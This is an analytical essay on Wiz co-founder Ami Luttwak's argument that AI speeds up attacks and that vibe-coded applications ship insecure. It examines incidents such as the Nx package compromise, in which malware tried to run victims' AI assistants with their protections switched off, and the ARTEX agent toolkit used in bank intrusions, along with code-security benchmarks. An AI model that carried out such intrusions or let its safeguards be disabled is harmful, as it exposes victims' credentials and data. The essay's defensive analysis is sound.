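# Ami Luttwak on AI-driven attacks, vibe coding and the shrinking time for defense

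## Who Ami Luttwak is and what he argues

Ami Luttwak is an Israeli entrepreneur and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Wiz, which sells security software for cloud computing, the rented servers and storage on which other companies run their own software. In interviews and talks since 2025, he has argued that artificial intelligence is upsetting the balance between people who attack computer systems and people who defend them. He says developers now use AI to build software faster than anyone can check it, and attackers use AI too, so security teams have to adopt it quickly themselves. Many people in the security industry say something similar, but Luttwak is in an unusual position because he heads a research team with a record of finding serious flaws, and his company sells tools that do what he recommends.

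### From Adallom to Google

Luttwak led a research and development team in the Israeli Intelligence Corps and holds two computer science degrees from the Hebrew University, according to *Ami Luttwak*, a biography published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In 2012 he founded Adallom with three friends from his military service, Assaf Rappaport, Yinon Costica and Roy Reznik. Adallom made a "cloud access security broker", software that sits between a company's staff and the online services they use and enforces the company's rules. Microsoft bought Adallom for $320 million in 2015, according to Ynetnews's *Still rents, rides public transit*. Luttwak then became chief technology officer of Microsoft's Cloud Security Group.

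The same four men founded Wiz in 2020. The pandemic was pushing companies to move their computing to the cloud, and the founders dropped their first idea, about exposed networks, to work on cloud security. Wiz says it reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within 18 months, according to The American Bazaar. That figure had reached $750 million by March 2025, as Konrad (2025) reported in *Exclusive Interview*. Google agreed that month to buy the company for $32 billion in cash. Wiz then had roughly 2,000 employees, and Fortune expected the deal to make its founders billionaires. Google completed the purchase, its largest ever, in March 2026, as JNS reported in *Google closes record $32 billion deal for Israeli cybersecurity firm Wiz*.

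Luttwak also leads Wiz Research, a team that looks for flaws in widely used cloud services and software. The Cloud Security Alliance credits it with finding several, including those known as OMIGOD and ChaosDB and others in internet-address services that Amazon and Google run. More recently, the team used AI to find flaws of the kind Luttwak worries about. On October 21, 2026, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that AI had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. Some of the flaws let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in, whatever application the server hosts. At least one affects every version of PHP from the past decade.

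### Vibe coding, agents and the defense window

Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI model that writes the code, with little or no human review. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term. Kemper (2025), writing for the legal and security publication Lawfare, quotes his invitation to "fully give in to the vibes" and forget about the code. Others use the term more loosely. In The American Bazaar's account, the programmer still guides, tests and refines what the model writes, which is much closer to ordinary engineering. This looser usage blurs the distinction between reviewed and unreviewed code, which Luttwak's argument depends on because a programmer has a chance to catch mistakes only by reading and testing the code.

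Some of those mistakes are insecure defaults, which are unsafe settings or designs that a product has unless someone changes them. For example, a database might answer any request from the internet until its owner restricts it, so an owner who does nothing is exposed.

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, to reach a goal. Programmers use agents to write code, and security teams use them to investigate alarms. An agent running on a programmer's computer may be able to open the same files and use the same passwords as the programmer, so an attacker who takes control of the agent can gain that access too.

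To break in through a software flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. When a flaw becomes public, attackers can start work on an exploit while the organizations that run the software test and install the maker's repair, called a patch. The defense window is the time defenders have to fix or shield a flaw before attackers use it. In the PHP case, the language's maintainers released a patch on the day Wiz published its findings, and from that day the owners of affected websites were racing attackers, even if they hadn't heard about the flaw. Defenders used to have a comfortable lead, often of months, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Security in the Age of Instant Exploits* (2026), the introduction to an interview with Luttwak's colleague Alon Schindel.

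### What he said, and when

Luttwak's position grew between 2025 and 2026. His fullest early statement is a 2025 interview with Business Insider, which The American Bazaar quotes at length. He described the older way of securing a large company as centralized. Anyone who wanted to build something first went to the security team, which acted like a building inspector. He said this arrangement no longer fits because a builder can now vibe code something in an hour and there are "hundreds of developers for every one security person". Telecomlive's *Cofounder of the company Google bought for $32 billion says*, a short retelling of the same interview, adds his estimate that developers can build applications "a hundred times as fast as before".

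To see why the ratio troubled him, suppose a company has 200 developers and one security specialist who spends a 40-hour week entirely on review. Each developer gets 12 minutes of the specialist's time per week. That was little enough when an application took months to write. If each developer can produce a new one in an hour, most applications will go live before any specialist has seen them.

In that interview, Luttwak proposed shifting responsibility for security to the developers who build the software. "If you build it, you have to own it," he said, adding that nothing else would scale. Wiz would make security simple enough for any developer to handle, and he cited the iPhone as his model for ease of use. He also conceded that engineers resist, telling the security team that they have no time and will deal with the problem later.

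In a July 2025 interview with Alex Konrad of Upstarts Media, Luttwak emphasized the pace of his own industry. "Everything is moving at the speed of AI," he said, and Wiz had to move at that speed too because its customers relied on it to help them go fast with AI. Wiz had put great effort into a visual map of each customer's systems, but he thought AI might make that interface largely irrelevant within a year or two.

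TechCrunch released an episode of its podcast Equity with Luttwak on September 10, 2025. Its editors wrote in the episode description that AI tools produce more vulnerable code by default and that attackers are targeting developers' AI agents. Luttwak made the first point himself in February 2026, when he called a data leak at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a classic byproduct of vibe coding (Carrier Management, 2026). The same incident led him to complain to Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that nothing on the new internet reliably separates AI from humans.

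Luttwak sounded more urgent in a conversation with the Israeli newspaper Globes at its technology conference in June 2026, published as Globes' *Wiz cofounder*. The interviewer, Assaf Gilead, asked whether his predictions two months earlier about "dangerous" models and their effect on established defenses had come true. Luttwak admitted that he had not understood how quickly AI would affect cybersecurity. He said that hype usually runs well ahead of reality and most revolutions take time to have an effect, but he considered this one different because AI models had become better than the best humans at work on vulnerabilities. Organizations used to have a month to repair a critical flaw, he said, and now had hours. He described an arms race in which every new capability helps both attackers and defenders. He expected systems to end up more secure than before, but he also expected trouble for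 anyone who reacts too slowly.

Luttwak also said on a conference panel that AI could make defenders ten times more effective while bringing new risks, and that more than 70% of cloud environments already used AI systems. CTech's *The IDF needs to change its defense concepts* reports these remarks without a date, so it is unclear when he came to see AI as a help to defenders as well as a danger.

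### The argument in steps

Put together, the statements amount to an argument with four premises.

1. **Developers now build software faster than security teams can review it.** Luttwak said this in 2025, to Business Insider.
2. **That software is often insecure by default.** This dates from September 2025 in TechCrunch's description of the podcast, and from February 2026 in his own quoted words.
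3. **AI helps attackers find and use flaws sooner.** He said this in June 2026, to Globes.
4. **Defense at human speed cannot keep up.** This too belongs to June 2026, when he said that organizations must respond within hours and change their entire way of working to do so.

Luttwak concludes that defenders must use AI and that responsibility for security must spread from specialists to everyone who builds software. He argued for spreading responsibility in 2025. He was already talking about moving fast with AI that July, but it was in June 2026 that he said defenders must keep running the newest models to find flaws before attackers do.

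Two pieces of evidence from 2025 do not show Luttwak claiming that attackers find or use flaws sooner, though they might seem to. The American Bazaar introduces the Business Insider interview as a comment on hackers who use vibe coding, and the Equity description mentions attacks on developers' AI agents. But a hacker who writes tools with AI may save effort without finding a flaw before defenders do, and an attack on a programmer's agent exploits something the victim has installed. The phrase "human speed" comes from Luttwak's employer, Google Cloud. In a passage that goes on to describe Wiz's products, the company states outright that human-speed execution cannot keep pace with automated threats. Luttwak made much the same point to Globes.

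In 2025 Luttwak was mostly describing a race between the people who build software and the people who review it before it goes live. By June 2026 he was describing a different race, between attackers and the people who repair software, which starts when somebody discovers a flaw. Evidence about one race does not carry over to the other, because vibe-coded applications could be full of security flaws even if attackers were no faster than before, and attackers could become very fast even if careful humans wrote all the code.

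Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. If AI helps attackers and defenders alike, as Luttwak says, it isn't obvious why a defender who adopts it should come out ahead. His co-founder Yinon Costica told Computer Weekly that defenders know their own systems and can share that knowledge with a model, while attackers have much less to go on, so defenders who use AI on their own systems first stand a chance of winning. The idea is sensible, but it gives the advantage only to defenders who act before the attackers do.

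Luttwak's diagnosis is also in some tension with his demand that builders own their security. Part of the appeal of vibe coding is that people who cannot program can make working applications. Making them responsible for the security of code they have never read and could not understand assigns blame but does little to make the code safer. Luttwak would presumably reply that tools must do most of the security work, which is why he talks about self-service and the iPhone. But then his argument depends heavily on how good the tools are.

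The remedy has a drawback that Luttwak himself has raised. When Gilead asked about a US government ban on AI models, he answered that models, like the cloud, had become critical infrastructure, and that countries and companies should plan for interruptions. A defense that works only with the newest model stops working if that model becomes unavailable.

### Why his word is not enough

Wiz sells products that closely match what Luttwak recommends. He told Globes that defenders must simulate what attackers can do and must respond within hours. In April 2026 Wiz was promoting a move from human speed to "machine-speed defense" with three AI agents. The Red agent automates penetration testing, which means attacking a customer's systems with permission to find weak points. The Blue agent investigates threats, and the Green agent speeds up repairs. In November, eSecurity Planet's *Wiz AI Security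 Agent Launches to Find Hidden Enterprise AI Risks* (2026) reported that Wiz had launched another agent, which looks for risks in companies' own use of AI. Gartner's listing of a Wiz conference session (2026) combines the warning and the sales pitch in one paragraph, stating that AI has drastically accelerated the exploitation of flaws and that attendees will learn to close the gap with a type of platform that Wiz sells.

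The interest can also affect which remedy gets attention. Wiz's marketing guide *From Prompts to Production* says that a security gap in a vibe-coding platform's template recurs in every application built on it. The platform could therefore be expected to fix the template once for everybody, but the guide stresses that the organizations using these platforms remain responsible for security. Both conclusions may be correct, though Wiz has more reason to emphasize the second because those organizations are its potential customers.

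Luttwak's financial interest does not show that he is wrong about attackers becoming faster, and a company in this business may well see attacks before outsiders do. In *AI Cybersecurity for All Your Cloud and AI Applications*, Wiz claims more than 65% of the Fortune 100 as customers, and clients of that size have experts who would notice a baseless warning. But a warning is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would have kept quiet had it been false. A company that sells fast defense has reason to warn of fast attacks in either case, so Luttwak's warning should persuade a listener less than the same statement from someone with nothing to sell.

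Some of his claims are also easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone with the skill can examine the PHP flaws, and the language's own maintainers thought them serious enough to patch. His claim that the defense window is shrinking is harder to check, because he told Globes that "statistics" support it but did not name any. Wiz has made some admissions that weaken its sales pitch, and these deserve more trust than the pitch does. In February 2026, CTech reported that Wiz and Irregular, another Israeli security company, had found that AI agents could crack complex targets for a few dollars under human guidance but struggled to act independently. That result supports the idea that AI makes attacks cheaper, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans no longer play a part in them.

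## What counts as an AI-driven attack

The phrase "AI-driven attack" covers at least three kinds of attack, and Luttwak's claim that AI helps attackers means something different for each. In an AI-written attack, a person uses a model to write the messages or code and then attacks in the usual way. In a hijacked-assistant attack, malicious software instructs an AI tool that the victim has already installed. In an agent-run intrusion, the attacker gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent chooses and takes most of the steps. A fluent phishing email and a break-in by an agent can both be reported as AI-driven attacks, but defenders need quite different measures to stop them.

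### AI that writes the attacker's material

Attackers use AI models to research their targets and to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. In February 2026 Google Cloud described real cases in which groups used AI to speed up research on targets and to build rapport with them. This mainly reduces the effort and skill needed to write each message, and the attacker still has to carry out the rest of the attack.

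AI-written code is more relevant to Luttwak, who says that AI helps attackers find and use flaws sooner. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, published in May 2026, Google said it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day is a flaw that somebody attacks before a fix is available. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. This case is closer to Luttwak's claim than most, but it is only one example, and AI's role in it is Google's judgment.

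Some malware is harder to classify. The HONESTCUE family, which Google Cloud described in the same February report, requests new code from Google's Gemini model during an attack. It still belongs with AI-written attacks as long as its author decides beforehand what the code is for. If the model chose the next target or move, the malware would be closer to an agent.

### AI hijacked on the victim's machine

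Nx is a build system that programmers use to assemble and test large applications. They download it more than four million times a week from npm, a public store of reusable code. On August 26, 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx and several related packages on npm. Wiz researchers disclosed the compromise, according to CyberInsider's *Supply chain attack hits Nx NPM package with 4.6M weekly downloads*. The malicious code ran automatically after installation and searched the programmer's computer for cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets.

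The code also looked for the victim's own AI assistants, such as Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and tried to use them in the attack with their built-in protections switched off, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025). It copied access keys and wallets from thousands of developers to public pages on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*. Harel (2025), in *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c*, put the exposure at just over five hours and called this the first known case of attackers using such AI tools for reconnaissance and theft.

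An attacker who uses an AI assistant that can already open a programmer's files doesn't have to write a detailed search program or pay for a model, and security software may detect only a familiar tool doing familiar things. But in the Nx attack, the attacker got in through a poisoned package, which JFrog calls a classic method, and reached thousands of people because Nx was popular. An ordinary program can search for files too, so the theft might have gone much the same way without AI.

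The Nx compromise is therefore good evidence that AI tools on a programmer's computer give attackers something new to exploit, but poor evidence that attackers are getting faster. The natural defense is to limit what these tools can open and do, which a company can manage without any AI of its own.

### AI agents that carry out the intrusion

Most of the alarm in late 2026 concerned agents, and much of it concerned ARTEX, a penetration-testing suite from China officially meant for authorized testing. ARTEX connects a language model to hacking tools and lets the model work through a task. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), suites like this can link the stages of an attack, from scouting a target to acting inside it, and attackers who use them need less skill and carry out intrusions faster.

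ARTEX became widely known through attacks on South Korean finance. A Chinese-speaking hacker breached several institutions between late September and early October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The targets included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank. The attacks exposed customers' personal and credit card data and sometimes caused outages, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which summarizes a report by the news site BleepingComputer. The security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a suspect who may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). The attacker's records showed no specific plan to make money. If CrowdStrike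 is right, the case somewhat supports the point about skill, though how much depends on what the suspect could already do without the tools.

ARTEX's author withdrew it on October 8, the day after CrowdStrike published its findings. This came too late to matter much, because the code was open and others had made hundreds of versions. Free copies and a paid edition were still in use in late November, according to an FBI alert described in YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Not all of the users are amateurs. Wiz caught Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, trying to use ARTEX to reach further victims through their software suppliers.

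That same month, attackers broke into several companies that host software or AI models for other developers. Read and McCarthy (2026) gathered nine disclosures for Wiz in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*. The table shows what they relayed from each company, with a dash for any detail their article doesn't specify.

| Platform | Date (October 2026) | Cause, according to the company | Company's description of the attack |
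|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 | Access to credentials | Signs of an "agent swarm" |
| Andromeda | 9 | — | Part of an "industry-wide attack" |
| Zeabur | 14 | Access to credentials | — |
| Lightning AI | 15 | Access to credentials | — |
| OpenCode | 16–17 | A "legacy system" | Signs of an "agent swarm"; attempted distillation |
| Railway | 20 | A weakness in its build infrastructure | — |
| Warp | 23 | An outside supplier | Signs of an "agent swarm" |
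| CommandCode | 28 | — | Attempted distillation |
| Northflank | 30 | — | — |

The attackers looked for stored passwords and keys, especially keys to paid AI models. Thieves can sell that access, and some buyers may want it for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Zeabur is shutting down because of its incident. People on social media reported that thieves used keys stored at Railway to steal about $371,000 in cryptocurrency, and that stolen AI access led to bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars. Wiz itself tracked one stolen business key that somebody used to make about 800,000 requests to AI models in 30 hours.

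Many of these thieves were certainly after AI, but that doesn't mean AI carried out the thefts. Only three of the nine companies reported signs of an agent swarm. Read and McCarthy acknowledged that detailed technical information was mostly unavailable and that no single flaw or supplier linked the nine. They connected the incidents to agents largely because the incidents resembled other attacks involving agents. That resemblance gives investigators a reasonable working theory, but it is a weak basis for counting all nine as agent-run.

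The evidence is better for a campaign Wiz named ARTEX-Harvester. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) tied it, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organizations between late October and mid-November. The operator tried stolen passwords, open storage, sign-up pages and login systems in parallel, and approached a single target from more than 220 internet addresses. In one successful intrusion, the attacker moved from a company's private code to its cloud systems, took secrets and code, and gained administrative control of a group of machines. A skilled person could have done each of these things, but the agents let one operator pursue many organizations by many routes at once without giving each attempt much attention.

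Agents also shorten the work inside an intrusion. Google's researchers described an attack in September 2026 in which agents helped compromise a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials in under six hours (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). The security company Sygnia reported that a lone attacker took 72 hours to carry out a cloud attack that would normally take weeks (Muncaster, 2026, *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*). The "weeks" figure is an estimate, since nobody ran the same attack without AI.

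Both figures are relevant to Luttwak's premise that defense at human speed cannot keep up. A team that takes a day to look into an alarm would have responded long after the six-hour theft ended. Neither figure measures the defense window, which may close before an intrusion begins.

### How investigators infer that an agent did the work

A victim's records show that requests arrived but not whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent sent them, so investigators have to infer this from the traces left behind. ARTEX and similar tools make this easier because they label their own work. McCarthy and Ramati found words such as "pentest" and "recon", along with rising task numbers, in the names of accounts and resources that the agents had created. In ARTEX-Harvester, the task numbers continued from one victim to the next, which helped Wiz group the attacks together. Dekel and Fakterman (2026),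 writing for Wiz's competitor Palo Alto Networks in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, similarly reported that the agents they tracked used standard tools but left distinct traces.

The attackers' own files are stronger evidence. ARTEX shipped with its control panel open to the internet, the kind of insecure default Luttwak complains about, and many operators left it that way. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted more than 1,400 exposed panels. In the Korean case, CrowdStrike found unprotected folders on the attacker's servers that held ARTEX settings and session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The targets in those files matched institutions named in earlier reports, so investigators could link the files to the breaches with high confidence. Wiz used an operator's leaked logs to reconstruct another attack from both sides.

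Speed alone is weak evidence of AI because ordinary programs are fast too. In Wiz's case of the stolen business key, one machine made more than a thousand requests in under a minute, which a short script could do without any AI. Labels are better evidence, but legitimate testers also write "pentest" on their work, and an attacker can easily add or remove a label. The published cases could therefore overstate AI's role in some intrusions and miss others where the attacker removed the labels.

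Shared traces aren't proof of a single culprit either. McCarthy and Ramati warn that unrelated operators use ARTEX, and that their activity shouldn't be read as one campaign. A stranger who finds an open control panel might also be able to use it, and the logs would then mix two people's activity. At least one circulating copy of ARTEX contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to get in.

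A product's name may not reveal which model did the work. CrowdStrike found that the Korean attacker's copy of ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that some of the Claude Code sessions used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, which other companies make. A headline about Claude Code could therefore mislead readers about which model was used. Even a complete log leaves out what the operator did elsewhere, such as choosing the victims or buying stolen passwords, so it can show that an agent took part but not how much the human did.

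### Is AI's role exaggerated?

Phil Venables, who had been Google Cloud's chief information security officer for four years, thought in 2025 that people were overrating advanced attacks with AI. In an interview published as tl;dr sec's *Google Cloud CISO*, he said that attackers were using AI as everyone else did, to be more productive. They wrote better phishing emails and faked voices and videos. Venables thought the answer to most of this was login methods that resist phishing and better business controls, rather than AI. Google was not yet seeing much use of AI to find new kinds of flaws or to chain attacks in new ways, though he said, "I think it will come."

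In November 2025 Google Cloud reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying malware that used AI to change its behavior during an attack. Attacks by AI agents took longer to appear. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence work, said nobody had yet widely observed mass attacks by fully independent agents. Google still had not seen a fully autonomous attack from start to finish when it published its September report, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. By November 16, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a shift to "autonomous multi-agent frameworks".

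Wiz and Google, now one company, supply much of this evidence. McCarthy and Ramati call Google's threat researchers "internal partners", so agreement between Wiz and Google is not independent confirmation. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), published the same day as its November report, promotes the company's own AI defense product. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco are outside the Google group and describe the same trend, though they sell security too. The FBI and most of the hacked platforms don't sell security, and some of the platforms had to admit embarrassing failures. This evidence is enough to accept that attackers were using agents in real intrusions by late 2026, but not to establish what share of attacks the agents carried out or how often they acted without human direction.

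The most useful objection from 2026 is that AI may explain only part of an attack, even when the attacker uses it. Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reported that as South Korean banks promised to spend more on AI-powered security, CrowdStrike concluded that AI had given the hacker the tools but weak security had let the hacker in. CrowdStrike had documented the use of AI in that case more closely than anyone, so its conclusion hardly came from reflexive skepticism about AI.

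Wiz's own cases fit that assessment quite well. Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI all traced their break-ins to credentials, and McCarthy and Ramati describe the ARTEX-Harvester attacks as "far from stealthy". Wiz's existing detection rules caught the activity without having to identify an agent behind it. The 2026 incidents have made Venables's comments about attackers using AI to chain steps together out of date, but they are much weaker evidence that AI finds new flaws. The zero-day Google reported in May is better evidence of that than any of the October break-ins.

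His remedy has held up better than his description, but it has an important gap. Phishing-resistant logins protect people's accounts, while many of the keys stolen in October belonged to software and may work for anyone who has them. Companies can take the old precautions of limiting what such keys can do and replacing them often. But Wiz saw thieves testing stolen keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft, so a company that waits for a person to notice may replace them too late.

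## Why vibe-coded applications ship with insecure defaults

Luttwak's second premise is that vibe-coded software is often insecure by default. A vibe coder can publish an unsafe application without noticing. It is less clear whether AI makes such applications more common, since people published unsafe software long before AI could write it.

### How a working application can be unsafe

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI model for a page where customers can look up their orders. The model writes code that fetches an order from a database and displays it. The owner logs in, sees the right orders and publishes the site. But the code may not check that the person requesting an order is the customer who placed it. If it doesn't, a stranger could read other people's orders by changing a number in the web address. The owner's test could not reveal this because the owner never tried to open another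 customer's order.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to rebuild a component that imports files from an archive. The model read eleven related files, wrote the component and tested it with 33 checks of its own, fixing a bug along the way. The result passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four of their security tests. The model had called a standard file-reading tool in its ordinary mode, which lets an uploaded file choose what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool's safe mode and passed.

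*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) points out that models can often identify flaws in code they have just written, so ignorance isn't always the reason the code is insecure. In some cases, the paper found, a model had added a comment saying its code would be highly insecure in a real application. A vibe coder probably wouldn't read the code and so would miss the warning.

The mistake may also be outside the code that the model writes, either in the settings of a connected service, such as a database, or in the platform that builds and hosts the application. The builder can correct a setting but can't fix a flaw in the platform.

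### Moltbook's missing rules

Matt Schlicht, who created Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, said he hadn't written any of its code. The site stored its data with Supabase, which provides ready-made databases. A visitor's browser contacts such a database directly, using a key that anyone can find in the site's public code. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, this is safe if the owner has set up row-level security, the rules that limit which records each user may read or change. The key then only identifies the project. Moltbook had not set up these rules, so anyone who copied the key could read and alter the whole database.

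Wiz's researchers found the key within minutes of browsing the site. The database held 1.5 million tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account, and private messages in which some users had shared their OpenAI keys. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on January 31, 2026, and Moltbook secured the first tables 83 minutes later. But outsiders could still edit posts, and Wiz kept finding exposed tables until the last fix at 1:00. Although Wiz traces the leak to a single configuration setting, the repair took four fixes over almost three hours.

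Reuters reported that Moltbook exposed more than 6,000 email addresses of agents' owners, while Wiz's headline figure is 35,000. The two figures are compatible because Wiz also found a table of 29,631 people who had signed up for early access to a planned product, and together the two groups total a little over 35,000. Moltbook had about 17,000 owners, so most of their records presumably contained no email address.

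Luttwak told Reuters that with vibe coding, "many times people forget the basics of security". Some builders may never have learned that such rules exist. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who found the same flaw independently, said that Moltbook's popularity "exploded before anyone thought to check" the database. A hand-written site could also become popular before anyone checked its database, and a hurried programmer could leave out the same rules. Moltbook illustrates how vibe coding can cause a leak, but one case cannot show that vibe-coded sites leak more often than hand-written ones.

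### Base44's broken front door

Base44, a vibe-coding platform owned by the website company Wix, had a different flaw in July 2025 that let strangers into private applications. Customers could restrict an application to invited people who signed in through their company's login system. But Wiz found that the platform's functions for registering and verifying new users required only the application's ID, which was visible in its web address. Anyone with the ID could register, confirm the account with an emailed code and gain access. The affected applications included internal chatbots and personnel systems.

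The flaw would have exposed even a builder who had chosen the strictest setting and read every line of the application's code. Luttwak's rule that whoever builds software must own its security makes little sense here. But Wix fixed the flaw for every customer within 24 hours, which nobody could do for thousands of separately misconfigured databases. It found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw.

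Base44's default settings also let anyone sign up to use an application, as did one of its two settings labeled "private."

### How many applications are exposed

In a separate investigation of vibe-coded applications, Wiz described four common flaws. Some applications checked the visitor's password inside the browser, so the correct password was in the code every visitor downloaded. Others put secret keys in that code, including keys to paid AI services that, unlike Moltbook's database key, should never be public. The third flaw was missing or overly permissive database rules, which also caused the Moltbook leak. Finally, many internal tools were on the open internet with no login.

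The best-known finding from this work is that one in five organizations build on vibe-coding platforms and so expose themselves to these risks. NameOcean's *The Reality Check Week*, in a passage about Wiz, states that 20% of AI-built applications have significant security issues. If that figure comes from Wiz's finding, it is a misreading, because Wiz reported a share of organizations, not of flawed applications, and didn't say how many applications it examined.

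Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that RedAccess, an Israeli security company, found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and that about 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. Another account of the research, *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, says instead that about 5,000 applications had virtually no security and that around 40% of those, or about 2,000, exposed sensitive data. The two counts differ enough that neither should be given much weight.

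The platforms objected to the findings. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that public applications are expected to be accessible and that owners can make them private with one click. Base44 said the owners of two applications had deliberately made them public. These are fair objections to the total, but Axios itself confirmed several leaks, including details of clinical trials and a Brazilian bank's internal finances.

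RedAccess also found that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed the setting. This is an insecure default in the strict sense, and it is unrelated to how well an AI model writes code. RedAccess's chief executive, Dor Zvi, said that his mother builds things with Lovable and is unlikely to think about who should have access to them.

### What the tests measured

The most quoted statistic about AI-written code is that models chose an unsafe solution in 45% of test cases. It comes from Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning software. According to Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025), the company gave more than 100 models 80 short functions, each with a piece missing and a comment describing what the piece should do. Every gap had at least one safe and one unsafe solution. Veracode didn't mention security in the instructions and used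 its own scanner to judge the answers.

Veracode's 45% figure doesn't apply to all AI-written code, because Veracode deliberately chose tasks that contained a trap, and much ordinary code has none. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) studied AI-written code in public GitHub projects and found no identifiable flaw in 87.9% of it, which is compatible with Veracode's result.

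In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models wrote safe code 56% of the time on average, barely changed from a year earlier. GPT-5.5 was the best of 11 new models at 68%, slightly below the 72% that GPT-5 Mini had scored the previous October. Underhill (2026), in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, shows that the results varied enormously by type of vulnerability. Models avoided SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form, about 83% of the time, but avoided cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers, only about 15% of the time. The overall average therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks Veracode chose.

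Tenzai, which makes an AI hacking agent, tested complete applications instead. It had five coding agents each build the same three applications from instructions that listed features but gave no security guidelines. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69 flaws across the 15 applications, or between four and five each. A talk summary from AppSec Day Israel (2026) reports 70, all verified by people.

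None of the 15 applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. The agents often failed to sanitize user input, but the standard components they used made it harmless. This may explain why models did so poorly on cross-site scripting in Veracode's results, since a model given a single function can't rely on protections elsewhere in the application. Veracode acknowledges that a model may be unable to determine which values need sanitizing.

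The agents did much worse on rules specific to each application. They struggled with complicated permissions even when the instructions described them clearly. Four of the five let a customer order a negative number of items. The agents almost never added protections that nobody had requested, such as a limit on login attempts. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports similar gaps in a test by another vendor, DryRun Security, in which three agents often left out security components or made mistakes in login logic.

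Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger test of newer models. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the affected code and asked six leading models to write it again at three scales. The instructions described only what the software should do. The models produced working code for 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25%. Across all six, the rate was 34% for memory safety, where the defense is usually a check inside the code being written. It was 18% for access control and below 1% for information exposure, where the program reveals data it should withhold.

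Models seem to have picked up careful programmers' habit of checking the length of a list. But someone has to decide whether a receptionist may read a patient's file, because no habit covers it, and a request that lists only features leaves that decision out. This explains Moltbook better than a general claim that AI writes bad code, and it fits the finding that classic web flaws are becoming rarer in AI-built applications while permission errors persist.

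### Do people write safer code?

None of these failure rates shows that AI is worse than a human programmer. Wu and colleagues' benchmark is especially unsuited to that comparison because its tasks come from places where a real project's code had a security flaw, so the original code fails every security test by design. Other programmers might have done better, but nobody tested them on these tasks. Some models also reproduced the original code from memory, including the flaw. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) also gives agents tasks from points where human developers introduced vulnerabilities, and argues that a fair test requires this. Such a test can show whether AI repeats human mistakes, but not whether AI or humans make more mistakes overall.

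In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions on real projects from programmers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. They ran Semgrep, a scanner that looks for risky patterns, on the code before and after each change. Changes written almost entirely by an agent introduced 0.47 security findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for changes written by people and 0.15 for changes that people and agents wrote together.

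This is the best evidence for Luttwak's premise, though it has weaknesses. The programmers volunteered, and they may have given agents different work from what they did themselves. If agents mostly built new web pages while people adjusted old code, that could explain part of the gap. Baumann and colleagues also define vibe coding by who wrote the code, whether or not anyone reviewed it. These users corrected or interrupted their agents about half the time, so people who never look at the code might do worse. A code scanner would be unlikely to detect a missing rule in an outside database, so the comparison is weak evidence about leaks like Moltbook's.

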